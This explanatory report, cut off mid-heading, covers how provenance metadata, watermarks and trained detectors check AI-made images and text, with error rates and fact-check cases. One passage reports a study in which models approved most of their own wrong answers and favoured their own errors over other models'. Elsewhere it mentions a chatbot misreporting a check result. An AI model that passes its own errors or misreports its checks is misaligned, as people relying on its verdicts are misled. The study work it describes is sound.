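# Using AI to Verify AI-Generated Content: Reliability, Shared Errors and Conflicts of Interest

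## What is being checked, and with what

AI verification of AI-generated content means using an AI system to judge content that it or another AI system produced. People use it to find out whether a picture, recording or text came from AI, and whether what it says is true. The generator is the system that produced the content, and a checker is any AI system that judges it. Checkers are now built into ordinary search engines, browsers and chat apps, so the people using them are often not specialists.

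In October 2025 an AI-generated picture of Elizaldy Co spread on Philippine social media. Co is a former lawmaker whom prosecutors have charged in a flood-control corruption scandal; he has denied taking kickbacks. The picture, which drew over a million views, seemed to show him on a street in Portugal, raising a hand to block the camera. People trying to track him down asked Google Search's conversational AI mode whether the picture was real, and it wrongly confirmed that it was. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025), in *AI's blind spot*, a report for the news agency AFP, traced the picture to a web developer in the Philippines, who had made it "for fun" with Nano Banana, the image generator in Google's own Gemini.

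Other methods had already worked by then. On 8 October, Interaksyon's *‘Sana totoo’* (2025) reported that the detection website AI or Not rated circulating images of Co as "likely AI generated". Five days later, the Philippine fact-checking organisation VERA Files published *‘Zaldy Co in Portugal’ photo AI-GENERATED* (2025). Its staff used a reverse image search to find the original post in a Facebook group for AI enthusiasts, which included the prompt. They ran the prompt again in Gemini and got a very similar picture.

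Timing also helps explain the failure. NDTV's *When AI Tries To Identify AI* (2025) carried the AFP story on 20 November 2025. The same day, two Google vice presidents, Kohli and Richardson (2025), announced in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that Gemini would start checking for SynthID, the invisible watermark Google introduced in 2023. AI mode gained the check in May 2026, Search Engine Journal reported. So the Filipinos who asked in 2025 probably had a watermarked picture and a tool that did not yet read the watermark.

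### Authenticity and accuracy

The question "Is this real?" combines questions about authenticity and accuracy. Authenticity is whether content is what it appears to be, including whether AI made or altered it. Accuracy is whether its claims are true, regardless of who or what made it.

Co's travels show that whether a picture is authentic and whether its claim is true are largely separate questions. The Portugal photograph was fake, but Interaksyon cited reports that he had left Singapore for Madrid on 24 September. By June 2026 his last confirmed location was France, according to VERA Files' *Post recycles AI-GENERATED video of Zaldy Co in custody* (2026). Anyone who took the fake as a sign that he was not in Europe was therefore probably wrong. Another fake picture, with Gemini's logo in the corner, showed him under arrest in the Czech Republic, and that event more or less happened. VERA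 Files, which exposed the picture, also reported that President Ferdinand Marcos had confirmed on 16 April 2026 that Co had been stopped while trying to cross from there into Germany.

A genuine photograph can be just as misleading. After Ukraine struck a gas plant at Orenburg in southern Russia on 19 October 2025, a photograph of firefighters at a huge fire circulated online as a picture of the damage. CEDMO, a Central European fact-checking hub, pointed out that it was taken in the Kursk region more than a year earlier. A checker that returned "not AI-made" would have been correct but would not have exposed the false claim about where and when the photograph was taken.

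AI-written text can be true. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on the Claude models, includes a quiz question about which of three Latin names belongs to the ant. Claude picks Formicidae, which is correct. A teacher may have good reason to care that a pupil's answer came from Claude, but the source doesn't affect whether the answer is correct.

Authenticity is also a matter of degree. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Showing Donald Trump Walking With JFK Jr. Is AI-Generated* (2026) concerns a real photograph of Trump alone, from June 2025, to which JFK Jr. was added. Full Fact, the British fact-checker that published *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets*, asked Google about an earlier picture, supposedly of the aftermath of the Los Angeles fires. A spokesperson said it was impossible to confirm how, or how much, AI had been used in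 it, although the picture carried Google's own watermark. "AI-made" can therefore cover anything from a scene that never existed to a retouched sky, and many checkers do not distinguish between them.

### Four kinds of checker

Checkers differ most in what they take as evidence.

A reader of provenance marks checks for a signal of origin that the generator or camera attached to the content, not whether the picture looks plausible. The signal is either signed metadata, which travels with the file, or a watermark hidden in the content itself. A sample result in OpenAI's developer documentation gives the issuer as OpenAI, the model as "gpt-image", and the time of creation to the second. In September 2026, a hidden watermark from OpenAI's tools showed that the Jenner half of a side-by-side picture was fake, while the Melania Trump half was a real photograph (Lead Stories, *FAKE Caitlyn Jenner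 Image Used In Melania Trump Comparison*, 2026). A missing mark is much weaker evidence, because screenshots and file conversions can destroy marks and many generators never add one that a given reader can detect.

A trained detector can check content that carries no mark. Its developers train a model on AI-made and human-made examples until it can tell them apart by features such as word choice in a text. The result is usually a percentage. In the Trump case, two online detectors put the likelihood of AI-generated content at 99% or more. A detector can correctly identify an image as AI-made but misidentify the generator. AI or Not's *AI-generated image of Zaldy Co on a city street with hand raised* gives a 90% likelihood of AI for what seems to be the same Co picture. But it lists Stable Diffusion, an unrelated image generator, as the probable source at 64%, with Nano Banana at 20%.

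The Filipinos who turned to AI mode used an assistant, meaning a general chat model such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok. An assistant with no special tool can offer only its own impression of the content. It may point to odd fingers or stiff prose, and it may be right, but it may not have been trained for the job or tested to see how often it errs. For text, OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that ChatGPT cannot reliably determine whether AI wrote a passage, or whether ChatGPT itself did. An assistant may now also run a mark reader in the background. Gemini's answer to "Is this AI-generated?" combines a search for SynthID with what Kohli and Richardson call "its own reasoning", so one reply can mix hard evidence with an impression, and the user has to find out which part is which.

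Checking accuracy requires a model that compares claims with sources. ChatGPT does this when it searches the web and returns an answer with citations. The check depends on the documents it finds, and some sources are unavailable because they are behind paywalls or on sites that block automated access. This kind of check can't show who wrote the text, but it could help with the Orenburg photograph if it found the earlier publication.

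### False flags, misses and false acceptances

An authenticity checker can make two kinds of error. A false flag is when it labels content as AI-made that is not, and a miss is when it fails to identify content that AI did make. One example is the reader for OpenAI's hidden text watermark, which ChatGPT adds for users in the European Union. OpenAI reported in late 2026 that the reader, when set to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake, found the mark in 69.0% of Spanish texts, the best result among 24 languages. At those rates, a thousand unmarked texts and a thousand marked Spanish texts would produce about 10 false flags and 310 misses.

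| | Verdict: AI-made | No such verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 marked AI texts | 690 caught | 310 misses |
| 1,000 texts without the mark | 10 false flags | 990 rightly passed |

The miss rate, the share of AI-made items that were missed, is 31%, and the false-flag rate, the share of other items that were wrongly flagged, is 1%. In Romanian, the watermark reader found 42.2% of marked texts at the ordinary watermark strength, a miss rate of nearly 58%. These figures are for texts that carry OpenAI's watermark, and the reader would miss almost everything from other companies' models.

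Describing a checker takes two rates, the share of AI text it catches and the share of human text it wrongly flags, and a single "accuracy" figure can hide both. OpenAI's trained text detector caught 26% of AI-written text and falsely flagged 9% of human text in the company's own tests, according to the law firm Foley. When OpenAI withdrew the tool in July 2023, ProPakistani's *AI Checking Tools Don’t Actually Work, Not Even ChatGPT* (2023) attributed the withdrawal to a "26% accuracy rate". The tool was poor, but 26% was the share of AI text it caught. On an even mix of human and AI texts, about 58% of its verdicts would have been right. The chance that a given verdict is right depends on that mix as well as on the two rates.

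The main error to watch for when checking accuracy is false acceptance, where a checker approves a wrong answer or claim. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models approved 71.0% of their wrong answers. All six were small models that anyone can download, so the figure may not hold for the strongest commercial systems. Jin and colleagues call an approved wrong answer a "false positive" because a positive verdict in their study means "correct". In AI detection, a positive verdict means "AI-made", so a false positive is human work wrongly flagged as AI-made.

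### Why a model keeps no record of what it made

Google's AI mode failed to identify the Co photograph as AI-generated, and the error was newsworthy because the image had been made with another Google product. AFP described the tool as having "generated the image itself", but Nano Banana made the picture and AI mode only answered the question about it. Even if a single model had done both, it would have had no memory of making the picture.

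A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. Given some text, it calculates how likely each possible next word is, picks one partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which might continue with "right", "around" or "back". An image generator similarly learns how pixels relate to one another and to captions, and produces new pixels to match a request.

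Training sets a model's weights, and the software developer Simon Willison explains that the model file never changes while people chat with it. The model appears to remember a conversation because other software sends the earlier text back to the model. By default, a program that uses Claude must send the full conversation with every request, and Anthropic notes that the programmer can write the earlier replies instead of using Claude's own. So when a teacher pastes an essay into a new chat and asks whether the model wrote it, the model has only the text, with no record of where it came from.

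Willison points out that many providers' terms allow them to use people's chats to improve their products, so a provider may hold logs that its model cannot access. A provenance mark avoids the need for those logs by attaching evidence of origin to the content.

### Shared errors and shared interests

Two problems arise when AI checks AI, and the Co case raises both. The first is shared errors, where a checker related to the generator may fail on the same items the generator got wrong. This relation, or lineage, can come from a common developer, base model or body of training data, or from training on each other's outputs. The second is shared interest, where a company that sells generation may also supply the verification and so have a stake in the verdict. In the Co case, Google owned both the tool that made the picture and the tool that passed it.

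The Co case may involve neither favouritism nor a shared error. Eugenio and colleagues found a second fake, a picture of a protest march in Pakistan-administered Kashmir made with Gemini. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both classified it as genuine. Microsoft had no obvious reason to protect a Google product, so favouritism is a poor explanation for Copilot's mistake. The two mistakes are also weak evidence of a shared error in the strict sense, because two checkers that are bad at spotting fakes will often fail on the same picture. Their errors are correlated only if they coincide more often than chance would produce, and one picture cannot show that.

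Jin and colleagues could test whether models favor their own errors because they had each of six models judge wrong answers from all six, with the source hidden. After adjusting for differences in how lenient the models were and how convincing the wrong answers were, they found that each model was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, depending on the model. If a model accepted another's errors half the time, it would accept its own about 70% of the time at the low end of that range and about 90% at the high end. No product was on sale and no model's owner stood to gain from a misread scan, so this pattern appeared without a commercial conflict of interest.

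The opposite case is OpenAI's public tool for checking whether an image came from OpenAI. It looks for a mark and does not judge the picture's content, so it cannot repeat the image generator's mistakes about hands or shadows. Yet OpenAI makes the generator, adds the mark and runs the tool, which at launch covered only the company's own content, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI also decides who may use the tool that detects its text watermark. Research and academic institutions can apply, and the company reviews them case by case. This is not evidence that the results are skewed, but a newspaper that wanted to check the 69.0% figure would need to find an approved institution to do it.

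A company that sells verification can have a conflict of interest even if it doesn't make generators. Alon Yamin, the expert who told AFP that chatbots are "unreliable for tasks like fact-checking", is chief executive of Copyleaks, which sells a detector. The Co photograph supports his claim, but chatbots also compete with his company's product.

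## Looking for the marks that generators leave

Looking for provenance marks is a sensible way to start an authenticity check. Several large companies now use both signed metadata and hidden watermarks, and EU law has required AI providers to mark their output since 2 August 2026.

### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founding members include Adobe and Microsoft. The group had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. The metadata is known publicly as Content Credentials.

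When a generator produces a picture, its software can write a short record that names the program, the time and any edits. The software then calculates a hash of the file, a string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel, and adds it to the record. The company signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only it has. To check the file, checking software calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. It also tests the signature against the company's public key, which anyone can obtain, and checks that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. If all three checks pass, the record belongs to that file and nobody has changed either of them since the signing.

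Checking credentials requires no secret, so any program that supports the standard can read any company's credentials. OpenAI has added them to its images since 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude attaches them to image files such as PNGs and JPEGs.

Cameras and ordinary photo editors also write Content Credentials, so a valid credential is not in itself a sign of AI, and the user has to read the record. The signature also does not prove that the scene is what someone claims it is. Antipov (2026) takes this point from the C2PA's own warnings in *Детектор сказал «не ИИ». Почему верить ему нельзя*, a survey of checking tools for a Russian security site. A signed photograph of the fire in Kursk could still have circulated as a picture of Orenburg, although a date in the record would have exposed the false claim to anyone who looked.

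Metadata is stored alongside the picture, so people lose it without noticing. A screenshot creates a new file without the original metadata. OpenAI says that uploading, downloading, resizing or converting a file can also strip or break its credential. A picture that has passed through a few group chats has often been through several of these steps.

### Hidden watermarks in images

A watermark embedded in an image's pixels remains in copies of the image, including screenshots. The most widely used is Google's SynthID, which began in August 2023 as a trial for some of the company's cloud customers.

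Google DeepMind trained two neural networks together, one to embed a mark in a finished picture and one to read it. The embedding network changes pixel values by amounts too small to see. The training program then damages the picture as ordinary sharing would, for example by cropping, shrinking or compressing it, and passes the result to the reading network, which classifies it as marked or unmarked. Training penalises the pair for wrong classifications and for visible changes to the picture. Over many rounds, training produces a faint pattern that no engineer designed and that the reading network can still recognise in a damaged copy.

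This design makes SynthID harder to remove than metadata but less open, because reading the mark requires the trained reading network. The company that controls that network decides who may check content and through which product. The mark also holds less information than a credential, and usually shows only that the company's AI made or edited the content.

A reading network produces a score, unlike a signature check, which either passes or fails, so somebody has to choose the score at which a picture counts as marked. A lower threshold catches more damaged marks but wrongly flags more unmarked pictures. Google's tool can also return "Unsure" for inconclusive scores.

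### Watermarks in text

A watermark in text has to go into the choice of words, since there are no pixels to adjust. A language model makes that choice partly at random, which leaves room for a pattern.

Researchers at the University of Maryland published a simple scheme for this in 2023. Before each new word, the program feeds a secret key and the preceding word into a function that divides the vocabulary into a green list and an equally large red list. The division looks random, but anyone who has the key can reproduce it. The program then makes the green words slightly more probable before the model selects one. The lists are redrawn for each word, so the same word may be green in one place and red in another, and no reader would notice a preference.

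The checker doesn't need the model, only the key and the text. It recreates the lists at every position and counts how many words were green. In a text without the mark, about half should be. For 200 words that means 100, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. If the checker finds 130 green words, the distance from the average in standard deviations is

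z = (130 − 100) / √50 = 4.24

A text without the mark would score this high by chance about once in 90,000 tries. That does not mean this particular text has a one-in-90,000 chance of being unmarked. A university that ran the test on a million unmarked essays should expect about 11 to score this high.

The evidence weakens quickly when the text is short or edited. In the table, the watermark strength stays the same, with 65% of the model's words on the green list, and only the text changes.

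| Text | Green words expected by chance | Green words found | z | Chance of this in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 100 | 130 | 4.24 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 200 words, half of them rewritten by a person | 100 | 115 | 2.12 | 1 in 60 |
| 40 words, unedited | 20 | 26 | 1.90 | 1 in 35 |

A teacher could not reasonably accuse anyone based on the last two rows. In a class of 35 honest pupils, one would probably write a 40-word answer that scored as high as the marked one.

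Green lists push the model towards certain words regardless of meaning. A stronger push leaves a stronger mark but can make the prose odd. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, avoids this by leaving the model's probabilities alone and changing only the source of the randomness used to choose words.

It works as a knockout tournament. The program draws several candidates for the next word from the model's ordinary probabilities, so a very likely word may be drawn more than once. It uses the key and the last few words of the text to give each candidate a score that looks random. The candidates meet in pairs, the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. The winners meet again with fresh scores, and the last candidate left becomes the next word. Across many contexts, no word tends to score higher than another, so each word appears about as often as it would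 without the tournament. A checker with the key recalculates the scores, which average higher in marked text than they would by chance.

Anthropic uses a version of this method for Claude, and its examples show why the mark is weaker in some kinds of text. After "The weather today was cold and", the candidates might include "overcast" and "grey", and the key can determine which is chosen without making the sentence worse. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", every candidate will be "Mathematica", so the key has no effect on the choice and leaves no mark. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry less of a mark than conversational prose. To test the effect on quality, Google DeepMind watermarked part of Gemini's live traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

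A mark in text is also a poor guide to authorship. Claude's watermark covers the words Claude chose, whoever had the ideas. If Claude only corrects the commas in a pupil's essay, it may change too little for the watermark to be detected. But if the pupil writes the essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, the translation carries a full watermark because Claude chose every English word. Anthropic says that a positive result doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it.

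According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, current and many older Claude models carried the text watermark by early December 2026, but some older ones may not do so reliably if a programmer changes the settings that control randomness. For now, only approved organisations may use the checker, including regulators, news media, fact-checkers and educational bodies. It detects only Claude's watermark, because each company has its own key. As of 13 August 2026, Search Engine Journal could find no specific policy on marking text from Meta or Microsoft.

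### Which tool reads which mark

Marking covers images much better than text, and image coverage improved sharply during 2026. On 19 May OpenAI announced that images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its API would carry SynthID as well as Content Credentials. Audio followed on 31 July. PPC Land reported that Google had marked over 100 billion images and videos by May.

In September, Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) used a SynthID mark to trace a fake photograph of Britain's home secretary to OpenAI's tools. The same picture made with ChatGPT a year earlier would have had no SynthID mark.

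The verification site that OpenAI opened in May now accepts audio files and PDFs as well as images, but it still checks only for the company's own marks. Google launched its public site, SynthID.com, on 7 October 2026. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presented it as a way to check for content from Google and its industry partners. At launch it covered content from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, according to *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026). Users have to log in to SynthID.com with a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account. Apple's content is due to be included "soon", according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

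Several large generators remain outside the SynthID partnership. Meta marks pictures from its Muse Image model with its own watermark, Content Seal. A survey of the new tools by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) found that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also has its own watermark and its own preview site for reading it. Antipov reports that Midjourney, a popular image generator, runs a similar service for its own hidden mark, which easily disappears when someone saves the picture again or posts it. Grok and the many open models that people run on their own computers are also not SynthID partners, and no company can ensure that the open models mark their output.

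| Content from | Mark | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Google (images, video, audio) | SynthID | SynthID.com, Gemini, Google Search, Chrome |
| OpenAI (images, audio) | SynthID, with Content Credentials on images | SynthID.com, OpenAI's site |
| Nvidia, Kakao | SynthID | SynthID.com |
| Meta's Muse Image | Content Seal | Meta's preview tool |
| TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance tools | ByteDance's watermark, Content Credentials | TikTok's preview site |
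| Midjourney | Midjourney's hidden mark | Midjourney's site |
| Claude (image files) | Content Credentials | Anthropic's checker or any C2PA reader |
| Claude (text) | Text watermark | Approved organisations only |

No single site covers the whole table, so a thorough search means uploading the same picture to several. Even tools that check for the same watermark can disagree. In a small test reported by eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026), Gemini recognised a cropped picture from Google's own model but missed one from ChatGPT. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* had warned that Gemini could recognise only Google's own content, and Antipov described the same limit in October. SynthID.com could therefore correctly identify a ChatGPT picture that Gemini misses. A chatbot may also misreport the result, as Schenk (2026) found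 in *Warning* when Gemini contradicted itself about a single video.

### When a tool finds a mark

A mark is strong evidence because a pattern that depends on a secret rarely appears by accident. In July 2026 a picture spread on Reddit and X that seemed to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. It was plausible because McConnell had gone into hospital on 14 June and had rarely appeared in public since. On 8 July the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in the picture, which settled the question of AI involvement. The watermark had survived even though people were sharing the picture as screenshots, which would have removed any metadata, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

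Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, called a SynthID mark "highly compelling" evidence when Full Fact showed him pictures that supposedly showed an earthquake in Afghanistan. Such a mark does not show how much of a picture AI made. Full Fact's *Story about struggling nurse posted on MP's social media accounts is 'fictional'* notes that the change could be as minor as brightening a real photograph. In the McConnell case, the watermark showed that AI had a part in making the picture, and the conclusion that the whole scene was false rested partly on the lack of any genuine photograph behind it.

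Tools can also report a mark where there may be none. On 21 October 2026, two weeks after SynthID.com opened to the public, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had classified five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images said they were not. Full Fact says Google then updated the tool, which now returns "Unsure" for the images.

The pictures may have been edited with AI despite the denials, since phones and photo apps now routinely offer AI retouching, and a politician may not know what an aide did to a picture before posting it. But Google's change to "Unsure" suggests that the original result was a false positive, or at least rested on a very weak signal, because a clear watermark would have given the company no reason to change it. If so, the tool had most likely treated borderline scores as positive.

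Five pictures are too few to estimate how often the tool wrongly flags unmarked pictures, and even a tiny rate could matter. People had used the check inside the Gemini app 50 million times by May 2026, PPC Land reported. A tool that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 unmarked pictures would label 5,000 out of 50 million as AI-made. Politicians' photographs are also among the most likely to attract suspicion, so people check them more often than holiday pictures. When a tool flags a picture whose owner credibly denies using AI, the result is worth checking again, preferably on the original file.

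### When a tool finds nothing

If the tool finds no mark, the image may be a genuine photograph, or it may be an AI-generated image that has lost its mark or never had one the tool could read.

The better tools make clear that a missing watermark does not rule out AI generation. Novak uploaded a picture made with Grok, which showed Donald Trump on a golf course with a purple McDonald's mascot. SynthID.com found no watermark and reported that it was "unlikely" that a partner's AI had made the picture, but added that it "may have been generated by a non-partner organization". OpenAI's site draws no definite conclusion from an empty result, even about OpenAI's own images. The danger is that a user who stops reading at "not detected" would think the Grok picture had passed a test.

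How often marks go missing depends on what has happened to the file. Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*, tested this for Reuters in July, in the week Meta released Muse Image and a preview of its checking tool. They generated 40 pictures, and the tool verified all of them. After they cropped each picture to between a third and a half of its original size, the tool failed to verify 22 of the 40 (55%).

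Meta's website had said that the tool could identify the company's images even after cropping. When asked about the results, Meta said that the tool was a preview and that the watermark was designed to survive common edits, but that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. Removing half or more of an image is fairly called heavy cropping, but people do it when they want one face out of a crowd, and the EBU lists cropping among the most common changes people make to a picture before sharing it again.

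Because the test used only 40 pictures, the true miss rate after such cropping could be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. Suppose a journalist thinks it equally likely that a tightly cropped picture came from Muse Image or from a camera. At the miss rate measured in the test, the tool would find nothing in 55% of the Muse pictures and, if it makes no false flags, in all of the photographs. An empty result should then lower the journalist's estimate of the chance that AI made the picture only from 50% to about 35%.

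An empty result would be much more informative for an uncropped original. The tool missed none of 40 such files, so its miss rate on them is probably below about 7%, and an empty result would be good evidence that Muse Image did not make the image. It would not help determine whether Midjourney or Grok did.

SynthID has failed in similar ways. In the eWeek test, OpenAI's site recognised an original ChatGPT picture but not a screenshot of it, although the watermark in the McConnell picture had survived screenshots. The EBU found that Google's tool missed a Google AI picture when it was photographed on a screen. These single trials are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that SynthID tends to survive screenshots without always doing so.

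Sarah Barrington, who researches AI at Berkeley, told Vyas and Davis that watermarks are useful despite such gaps, because catching even 90% of cases would be a great improvement on catching none. That argument works well for a platform that wants to label as many AI pictures as it can. It helps less with a single suspicious picture, because the person who made it may have wanted to avoid a mark. They could have chosen a generator that adds none or used one of the circulating tools that claim to remove SynthID. The miss rate among deliberate fakes is therefore probably higher than tests with ordinary crops and screenshots suggest.

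## Running a trained detector on text, images and video

Many AI-made pictures and most AI-written texts reach people without a mark they can check, so the next step is often to run a trained detector, which judges the content by its features. The best text detectors now make very few errors on long passages that a person or a model wrote alone. They do much worse on text from unfamiliar models and on human writing that AI has edited. Image detectors share both weaknesses, and ordinary file compression also makes them less accurate.

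### How a text detector reaches a score

The older method measures how predictable a text is. A program runs the finished text through a language model and looks up the probability that the model assigns to each word the author used. The usual summary is called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th word. If the model assigned every word a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4, and at 1/20 it would be 20. Generators mostly produce probable words, so their text tends to have low perplexity, and the program flags text below a chosen threshold. Some tools also measure burstiness, or how much predictability varies across the text.

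Plain human writing is predictable too, and newer versions of the method try to allow for that. DetectGPT, from 2023, makes many slightly reworded copies of a text and compares their probabilities with the original's. Rewording usually makes a model's own text less probable, because the model had already picked probable words, but it can make a person's text either more or less probable.

The other method is to train a classifier. Developers collect texts that people wrote and have language models write a counterpart to each, on the same subject and at a similar length. The classifier labels each text as human or AI, and the training program adjusts its weights when the label is wrong. Without the pairing, the classifier might learn to associate certain subjects with AI, which would be useless for checking essays that all answer the same question.

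Pangram and Originality.ai, two commercial detectors, are classifiers. A third, GPTZero, relies on perplexity and burstiness, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tested all three. But *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja et al., 2026) describes it as a trained classifier, so GPTZero probably combines the two methods.

Neither method produces evidence that a reader can inspect. A plagiarism checker can point to the copied page, but a detector usually gives only a label and a number, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out. An accused writer therefore has nothing specific to rebut.

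### A theoretical limit and a reply

As models learn to write more like people, detection should get harder. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) worked out an upper limit on how well any detector could perform.

The result depends on the total variation distance (TV) between AI text and human text, which is the largest possible difference between how often AI texts have some property and how often human texts have it. TV is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. Being flagged by a detector is one such property, so the share of AI texts a detector catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts.

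Applying the same rule at every false-flag rate gives a limit on the AUROC, a standard measure of detector quality. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The limit is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A more advanced detector could not exceed this limit, because the limit depends only on the texts.

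In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues accepted the formula but objected to applying it to one text at a time. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can collect many of its posts. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 60% of a bot's posts and 40% of a person's, so the TV is 0.2. A judgment based on one post is right 60% of the time. A majority vote over 25 independent posts is right about 85% of the time, and over 100 posts, about 98%. The number of posts needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV requires about four times as many.

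A longer text helps for the same reason, since it contains more word choices. But sentences by one author on one subject are not independent samples, and a teacher with a single short essay cannot collect more text. The reply is therefore much more useful to a platform looking for bots than to the teacher.

Ordinary AI prose still differed greatly from human prose in late 2026. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 4.1 on a large pool of public test documents averaging 751 words. It caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of the 9,687 human-written English texts. These rates imply that the total variation distance between the two sets of texts is at least about 0.97. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the team had no obvious wish to favor the company, since their main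 finding was that general chat models do just as well.

### Error rates on text

The best-known evidence against text detectors is now old. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors made almost no errors on the American essays. On the TOEFL essays, the average false-flag rate was 61.22%, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector, according to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The 18 essays flagged by all seven detectors had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. When ChatGPT revised the TOEFL essays' word choices to sound more like a native speaker's, the false flags fell sharply.

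Some free detectors still mistake non-native writers' work for AI-generated text. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts by non-native writers. The manuscripts came from an editing company that employs one of the paper's authors. On documents from before ChatGPT, false-flag rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. The four detectors that use only simple predictability scores each flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts. Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from two language models, flagged almost none.

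A low false-flag rate is not enough to make a detector useful, since a tool that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested Binoculars and three other free detectors on scientific abstracts that AI had rewritten. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human abstracts, all four missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every model in the test.

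Commercial detectors do much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested them in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, in six genres ranging from restaurant reviews to novels. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart to every passage. Epoch AI ran a similar test on the detector versions available in June 2026, using 495 human passages of about 500 words from before ChatGPT and passages by the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote some passages from a short, plain prompt and others in imitation of a particular author, after seeing five samples of that author's work.

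| Detector | Human texts flagged, Jabarian and Imas | AI texts missed, by model, Jabarian and Imas | Human texts flagged, Epoch AI | Plain AI texts missed, Epoch AI | Imitations missed, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 4% | 0.3% | 18% |

The Jabarian and Imas figures in the table use a fixed threshold of 0.5. Their headline results look better because for those they chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the test texts themselves. An ordinary user, who doesn't already know the answers, could not do this. With the tuned thresholds, Originality.ai missed at most 4.5% of any model's texts in any genre, but at 0.5 it missed 37.3% of the texts from Claude Opus 4. For Pangram, the best threshold was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels.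 Because the best threshold can vary this much, nobody should read a detector's score as the probability that AI wrote the text.

GPTZero objects that the researchers read the wrong field of its output. The company reran the test and reported 99.5% accuracy, just ahead of Pangram's 99.1%. GPTZero has an obvious interest in the result, but its complaint is plausible. In the original results, its false-flag rate was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, as one would expect if the field held little more than a yes or a no.

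Most of Originality.ai's false flags in 2026 were on fiction, where it flagged 16 of 165 human passages. It flagged none when the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, tested detectors on human writing. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reported that other detectors in that test wrongly flagged every text. Detectors therefore vary too much to trust or distrust as a group, and a result means little without the tool's name and version.

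The low false-flag rates for commercial detectors on text by non-native writers come from the companies themselves. Pangram reports wrongly flagging 0.032% of 25,021 such texts, or about eight, and GPTZero reports 1.1% of 91, or one. Both rates are far below the 61% reported in 2023, but GPTZero's sample is too small to rule out a true rate of several per cent.

### Short texts, imitation and new models

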